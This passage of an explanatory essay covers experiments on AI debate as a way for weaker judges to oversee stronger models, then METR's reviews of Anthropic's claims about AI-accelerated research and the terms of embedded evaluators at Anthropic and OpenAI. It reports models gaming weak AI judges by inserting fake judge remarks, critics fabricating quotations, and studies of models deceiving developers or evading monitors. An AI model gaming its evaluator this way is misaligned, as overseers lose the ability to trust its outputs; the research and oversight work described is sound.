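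But debate may have helped mainly by letting the judge see the most useful parts of the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. On the questions about a text, debate did no better than giving the judge the text.

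### How often the single adviser is wrong

In these experiments, a judge who always believed the single adviser would be right half the time, because the experimenters had in effect chosen its answer at random. The fact that it recommended an answer was therefore no evidence for that answer. An engineer's recommendation usually is evidence, because she recommends what she believes and is right more often than not. Kenton and colleagues themselves called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likewise presents debate's advantage as an advantage over consultants who are assigned the wrong answer half the time.

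For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed factual claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical masks. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 sessions with one adviser. Mainstream judges were right 71 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 56 percent after hearing one adviser. Sceptics were right 69 percent of the time after a debate and 64 percent after hearing one adviser, but chance could explain that difference.

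The single adviser's effect depended heavily on which side it had to defend:

| Judge's first answer | Ended right when the adviser defended the truth | Ended right when the adviser defended the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

So an adviser with a false claim to defend talked about half of the judges who had started with the right answer out of it. Taking both rows together, judges ended up right 84 percent of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37 percent of the time when it didn't. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, and judges respond to it in the same way, their accuracy is

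0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*)

When *q* is one half, judges with one adviser are right about 60 percent of the time, well below the 70 percent for debate. The two methods do equally well when *q* is about 0.7, and with an adviser who is right nine times in ten, the judges are right 79 percent of the time. This calculation is rough, since judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would presumably trust it more. But it suggests that someone with a very reliable adviser could do better by listening to it than by holding a debate. She would need some way other than its arguments to know that it was reliable.

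Kenton and colleagues also let the single adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. (*Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on people who rely on one AI adviser, also uses this version.) In Kenton's study, the AI judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judges slightly worse at accepting correct choices and much better at rejecting wrong ones. An opponent is therefore most useful when there is a serious chance that the adviser is mistaken or lying.

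### Judges who gained little

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by choosing judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge read only one exchange.

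Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single adviser. This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so some of its gain may be a return to normal, and 57.6 percent isn't far above guessing. Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. In a separate test, letting people discuss the debate added no further improvement.

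AI judges did worse, although GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so the debaters had little to add.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, explain more exactly when debate helps. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and did not force any model to defend a falsehood. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

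In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as testimony instead of testing them. One of these judges did its own checking in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in at most 31 percent when it also heard a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because the unsuccessful pairs lacked both conditions, we can't tell which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts.

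### Arguments too long to check

Bob could always find Alice's mistake about the primes because both players in the theory had unlimited computing power. Without that power, a liar may be able to hide a mistake where nobody can find it.

Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test which shows that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, so he can't say which of her hundred claims is false. If the rules require him to point to the mistake, he loses even though he is right. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It undermines the original idea described in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, that a failure to refute an argument reliably proves its conclusion.

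In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates that an honest player with modest computing power can win against a liar with vastly more. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is their reply to obfuscated arguments. Bob gives a probability that each step is true, instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she can't tell which step is false either, she has no good way to do this, so hiding the mistake doesn't help her.

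The reply puts honest players with long arguments at a disadvantage. As with Peirce's chain, small doubts add up. If an argument depends on a hundred independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, the whole argument has only about a 37 percent chance of holding. The method suits arguments that can survive small doubts about individual steps, which rules out many good proofs.

### Style, and debaters with the same blind spot

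A judge may also reward whoever sounds better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to get wrong answers accepted. Late in training, nearly all of its answers included remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. When the researchers trained the model against a real critic instead, these remarks disappeared and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it and 77.3 percent when the model was rewarded using the correct answers.

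The critic also learned tricks. In early trials it won almost every exchange by writing at great length. When the judge was weaker, the critic made up quotations and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. Limiting it to 150 words stopped it from winning by length, but a subtle error may take more than that to explain. Letting the first model answer the critic also helped the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

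Debaters may also share a mistake. In most of these experiments, both sides were copies of one model. If that model is wrong about a study's findings, neither copy is likely to correct the other, just as observers who made the same error confirmed each other's reports of N-rays. Assigning the copies opposite sides helps somewhat, because one must then argue against the false claim, but it may lack the fact that would refute it.

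Judges can share blind spots too, and some researchers have proposed using varied juries. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic, let them read a debate and then had them discuss it in panels of seven. When all seven were the same model, minority judges who had started with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those who had started with the false belief switched to the right answer only 8.6 percent of the time. With a mixture of models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the mixture of models may not explain all of the improvement.

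### Questions without an answer key

In all of these experiments, the researchers could look up the answer and score the judge. For a question like whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, a judge could still name the winner of a debate, but nobody could check whether the winner was right. High accuracy on questions about science-fiction stories is little evidence that debate would help in such cases. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to subjects where no one can verify the answer, since plausible or flattering arguments may be harder to see through there than in mathematics.

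The experiments are also fairer than most disputes among people. The two debaters had equal abilities, the same sources and usually the same number of words, whereas a tobacco company can pay for more speakers than its critics can. The judges also knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, but outside the laboratory both sides may be wrong. Giving both sides equal time there can make a nearly settled question look evenly divided.

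The AI debaters also had no careers, money or record of past predictions, so the experiments couldn't measure how much a listener gains by looking at these things.

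## Anthropic's claims about automated research and METR's reviews

A company has a stake in what it tells the public about the dangers of its models, unlike the AI debaters in those experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues for its own estimates of the risk from its models. In February 2026 it claimed that its models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. This is an AI safety claim, a statement that an AI system, or the way people build and use it, carries no more than a stated level of risk.

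Outsiders can check little of this because most of the evidence is inside the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports. It examined Anthropic's claims about automated research in May 2026, and again that autumn with far more access.

### Anthropic's threshold

If Claude does much of the work of building the next Claude, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work on its successor. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build another. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human help.)

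Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research, which Rodriguez describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

METR calls this an early warning threshold. A company could cross it while a catastrophe was still unlikely, so Anthropic's claim that the risk is low could be true even if its claim that it hasn't reached the threshold is false.

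### A right conclusion from inadequate evidence

The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic argued that the risk of any of them causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence Anthropic relied on, including internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. Anthropic summarised the survey's results in its report but did not publish the underlying evidence.

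METR thought the survey showed very little about the risk because Anthropic had asked too few people, framed the questions badly and offered answers that were too coarse. The number of people matters because even if one in ten of a company's researchers thought a model could do their job, a survey of 15 researchers would have about a one in five chance of including none of them.

METR also had evidence that people answer such questions badly. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster.

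Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. In a survey of 15 people, a single yes would raise the share from zero to nearly 7 percent. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. It also made a more basic objection to the argument, saying Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

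METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of reports is evidence only if somebody would probably have noticed and spoken up, which seems likely for a model that the public had been able to use for months. When only Anthropic's staff can use a model, a lack of reports from outsiders is almost no evidence.

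By May, the February report's conclusion looked true, but anyone who had believed it only because of the report had done so on inadequate grounds. Their grounds were still better than those of the man who trusted a bridge because of his horoscope, since the report contained some relevant evidence. Anthropic's own researchers may have been justified all along by unpublished evidence. A reader in May could reasonably believe the claim because of METR's tests, but those tests didn't make the case Anthropic had presented in February adequate.

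METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of rapid progress. It also wrote a second version of its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. These changes would count as uptake in Longino's sense, although METR still referred readers to its original review, which covered the report as METR first received it.

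### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report rated the risk from automated research low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company sounded less sure of this than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer show that the model lacks an important ability. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of how fast its research was going.

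Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The report ran to 186 pages and included much that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but he added that his favourable view assumed it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". He could not test that assumption, but METR could, because Anthropic had also given it a private version of the report.

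*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using other numbers from this version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators was at 1.97 times the earlier pace. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

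Anthropic hadn't told the public something it thought was false, since its best estimate was below 2. But a driver told that the load on a bridge is "not yet at the limit" would want to know if it was at 98 percent. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

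In September, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5, describing the model and its tests. Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

METR assessed the August claims in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible, a weaker claim than probable, that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further when she wrote about the situation in November. From her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, she said, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

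### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's review came with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

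Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and graded answers. It also gave figures for the computing power used to train models, the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers and spending on running AI agents. METR read internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of subjects agreed beforehand, but excluded especially sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information.

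Two Anthropic researchers met the METR team frequently, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably made the assessment better informed, but also made METR more dependent on the people it was checking.

### How METR reached 1.9

METR's main published evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic calculates it by adapting a public index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The slope of the models' scores over time shows how fast they are improving. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a company's models improve roughly as much in one year as they previously did in two.

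The confidence interval allows for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Taking everything into account, most METR staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that the team still disagreed about it. They also limited the claim to well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or another model can grade.

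The figure also depends on which models METR included. Anthropic's system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it added data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training the last of them in September or October.

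| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate from the index, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

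The Opus 5.5 card addressed acceleration due to AI, while METR's estimate from the index compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever caused the change.

Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos arrived earlier in 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump would be much less worrying than a lasting increase in the rate, because a jump needn't happen again. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. He may be right, but only Anthropic and the people it admits can test those models, so the rest of us have to trust the most important points on the graph.

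Even with the right scores, the estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade and make up much of real research. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a typical rate for those years would have been 20 percent higher, recent progress would be only about 1.6 times that typical rate. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and that the index had sometimes understated how much more useful the models were becoming.

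### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR itself thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

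Part of this is an argument by elimination, so if METR overlooked a cause, it would have credited that cause's effect to AI. Anthropic's staff could presumably have pointed out a missing cause, but readers can't judge how thoroughly METR looked, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent from the public version.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and the causes add together, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and everything else contributes 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 divided by 1.18). By that measure, AI has not met the threshold of doubling the pace of research. But if the total is 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives just over 2.

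So people can agree on METR's central figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. Someone who counts all the progress made in a year will say Anthropic more or less has, while someone who counts only what AI added can say it hasn't. A threshold meant to trigger precautions should specify in advance which progress counts. The two sides in the consciousness experiments had a similar problem, since they agreed on what to measure but not on how far a failure should change anyone's mind.

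### Why twelve times as productive is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, Infobae reports, and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 55 days of the work twelvefold but does not shorten the other 45, which the team spends waiting for experiments to finish. The project now takes about 50 days, so it goes only twice as fast. If the same speedup applied to 18 of the 100 days, the project would go about 1.2 times as fast, and if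 it applied to 80, almost four times as fast.

The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, as METR said, but also with much smaller or larger effects. Staff accounts of how they worked may be more useful. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was cautious about this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

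### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely. It could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible reading, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR therefore said the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal for questions this important.

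Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

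The safety argument is serious, because if a training method makes AI progress twice as fast, publishing it to prove that progress is dangerously fast would be self-defeating. However, a company that cared only about its competitive position would also want to hide the method, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more. Neither reason makes METR's conclusions easier to believe. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might let legislators read the full report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

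Deeper access seems to have made it harder for METR to publish what it learned. METR's earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and assessed a different part of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any of that review or vetoed it, but removed nothing. The October review relied only on the company's internal version of the risk report, whereas the November team had seen the details of how Anthropic trains its models and could disclose a smaller share of what it knew.

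### Whose word the public has to take

Most readers who accept METR's assessment are taking METR's word instead of Anthropic's. In May, METR complained that Anthropic's conclusion might be right but that its report did not contain enough evidence for it. METR's own November report has the same problem, at least in its public version. METR deserves some credit for admitting this.

METR's word still adds some evidence to Anthropic's. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. (How independent this leaves an evaluator is discussed in the next section.) Anthropic's interests are harder to judge. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome the news that progress has doubled but be alarmed that the company has crossed a safety threshold.

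The result also surprised METR, which had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research usually yields diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was not part of the assessment, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Evaluators who expected little acceleration would probably have reported little if the data had allowed it. Their conclusion is therefore better evidence than the same conclusion from people who had been predicting it for years, just as Richard Muller's confirmation of the temperature records was more persuasive because he had doubted them.

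METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Outsiders could not have learned from the public statements that the company thought it might already have passed a factor of 2. METR did more than vouch for Anthropic's claim here, because it gave readers a specific reason to trust the public wording less.

METR's word adds much less support for the data themselves. Anthropic supplied the scores, the compute figures and the people to interview. The sample tasks and graded answers may have let METR catch some mistakes. But if Anthropic had miscalculated the scores for Model 4, METR might well have repeated the error, as the homeowner's engineers would have repeated a mistake in Hall's soil survey. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because both used the same numbers.

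A reader therefore has good reason to believe that competent people who saw Anthropic's data think its progress has roughly doubled. She has less reason to rely on the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI, because that figure is a judgment based on evidence that she can't see and that the evaluators found hard to interpret.

When METR's report appeared, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its threshold. Anthropic could answer METR's complaint about the August report by publishing the full range of estimates it had shared in private. METR has meanwhile turned to evidence that doesn't depend on a company's permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, presents results from METR's tests of public models. Other researchers can test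 those models too, but they can't use them to check the scores of Models 2, 3 and 4.

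## The terms on which outsiders examine AI companies

METR could examine Anthropic's data in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic allowed it, and readers saw only what Anthropic did not redact. In September Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

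How far an evaluator's word can be trusted depends on details these promises left open, such as who picks the evaluator, whom she may question and who decides what she may publish. Two unnamed people told Reuters that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

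The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR works with both companies. But an evaluator limited to one company would depend on it more and could not compare it with others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on internal models and private information from several developers, although each developer decided which of its private information METR could disclose.

### The comparison with bank examiners

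Anthropic compared embedded evaluation to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But an American bank examiner has legal power to demand documents, and the bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. METR has no such power, so it can only complain or leave if Anthropic refuses to hand something over.

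Bank examiners keep most of their findings secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors couldn't have read them. An evaluator of an AI company has less power over it than a bank examiner has over a bank, but if she can publish, the public can read what she finds.

### Anthropic's three tiers

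Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic announced in mid-October. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. Six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the basic design of the models) remain off limits.

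METR can publish what it finds about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic being able to veto it. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better for readers than the terms of METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public.

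An evaluator who sees the original text can also tell readers whether a redaction seems fair. METR had already done this in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for which it read the unredacted version and judged the company's redactions on four criteria. Readers still had to trust METR about the hidden passages, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone for assurance that there were good reasons to hide them.

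Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

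Anthropic says it keeps approval over newer partners' reviews because those partners are still learning how its models work. A newcomer may misread a test, which would justify letting the company comment on a draft, but it could correct errors that way without being able to block the review. If Anthropic approves nine favourable reviews and blocks an unfavourable one, readers see only the favourable ones. The same thing happened in psychology when journals rejected studies that found no effect. Nobody has reported that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers of an approved one can't easily tell how much the approval filtered out.

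The third evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that neither firm mentioned this possible conflict in its press release. They had good reason to disclose it, since, as Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters, evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

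### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The claims are that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

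METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developers intended. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.

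Transluce, a research nonprofit, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see what they miss. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. This work may be very useful to OpenAI, but an assessor who reports mainly to the company is closer to a contractor than to an auditor. Mowshowitz makes much the same complaint.

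The terms for Apollo are the most fully described of the four, so they are the easiest to set beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators may see | Roughly what the company's risk teams see, with three kinds of information excluded | Material on the agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| Whom they may question | Staff, whom the company encourages to share information | Staff whom the company has selected, though Apollo can suggest others |
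| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Whether they may disclose redactions | Yes, and they may dispute them in public | Yes, and they may explain how the redactions affect their conclusions |
| Whether the company can block publication | No | Not the conclusions, but it can hold back what staff have said |

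OpenAI may also withhold data from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data look bad. It's hard to see how Apollo could enforce this. A training method that explains a model's bad behaviour may also be valuable intellectual property, which would give OpenAI a permitted reason to withhold it.

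Critics said these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, who called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators, so he knew the work, though he may also have a grievance about being fired.

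OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said these assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under test. Both sides may be right, because four months with unreleased models and training records is far more access than outsiders used to get but less than an employee has.

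### What Apollo may do with what it hears

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning the company vouches for it, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

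The rule has some merit, because the engineer may have misremembered or be repeating gossip. Once OpenAI attests to the claim, the company's assurance replaces one employee's word, and anyone misled by it can blame the company.

But the company is an interested party, and outsiders most need to hear the remarks it least wants to vouch for. Apollo could instead look for evidence itself, such as a gap in the monitoring records, provided that the weekend fell within the agreed period and OpenAI hadn't withheld the records for one of the permitted reasons. So OpenAI controls the evidence that would let Apollo stop relying on OpenAI's word.

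Readers can still learn something from a refusal. Suppose OpenAI would attest to 90 percent of harmless remarks and 40 percent of damaging ones. It would refuse 10 percent of the harmless remarks and 60 percent of the damaging ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a remark was damaging by six. If the company refused everything as a matter of policy, readers would learn nothing from a refusal. Even when a refusal is informative, readers learn that they should worry but not what the problem is.

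The rule matters less if few employees talk to Apollo. If someone who isn't on the approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would presumably deter an employee with an embarrassing story. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for. METR, by contrast, had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

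### Six people and a very large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with what Anthropic's employees produce.

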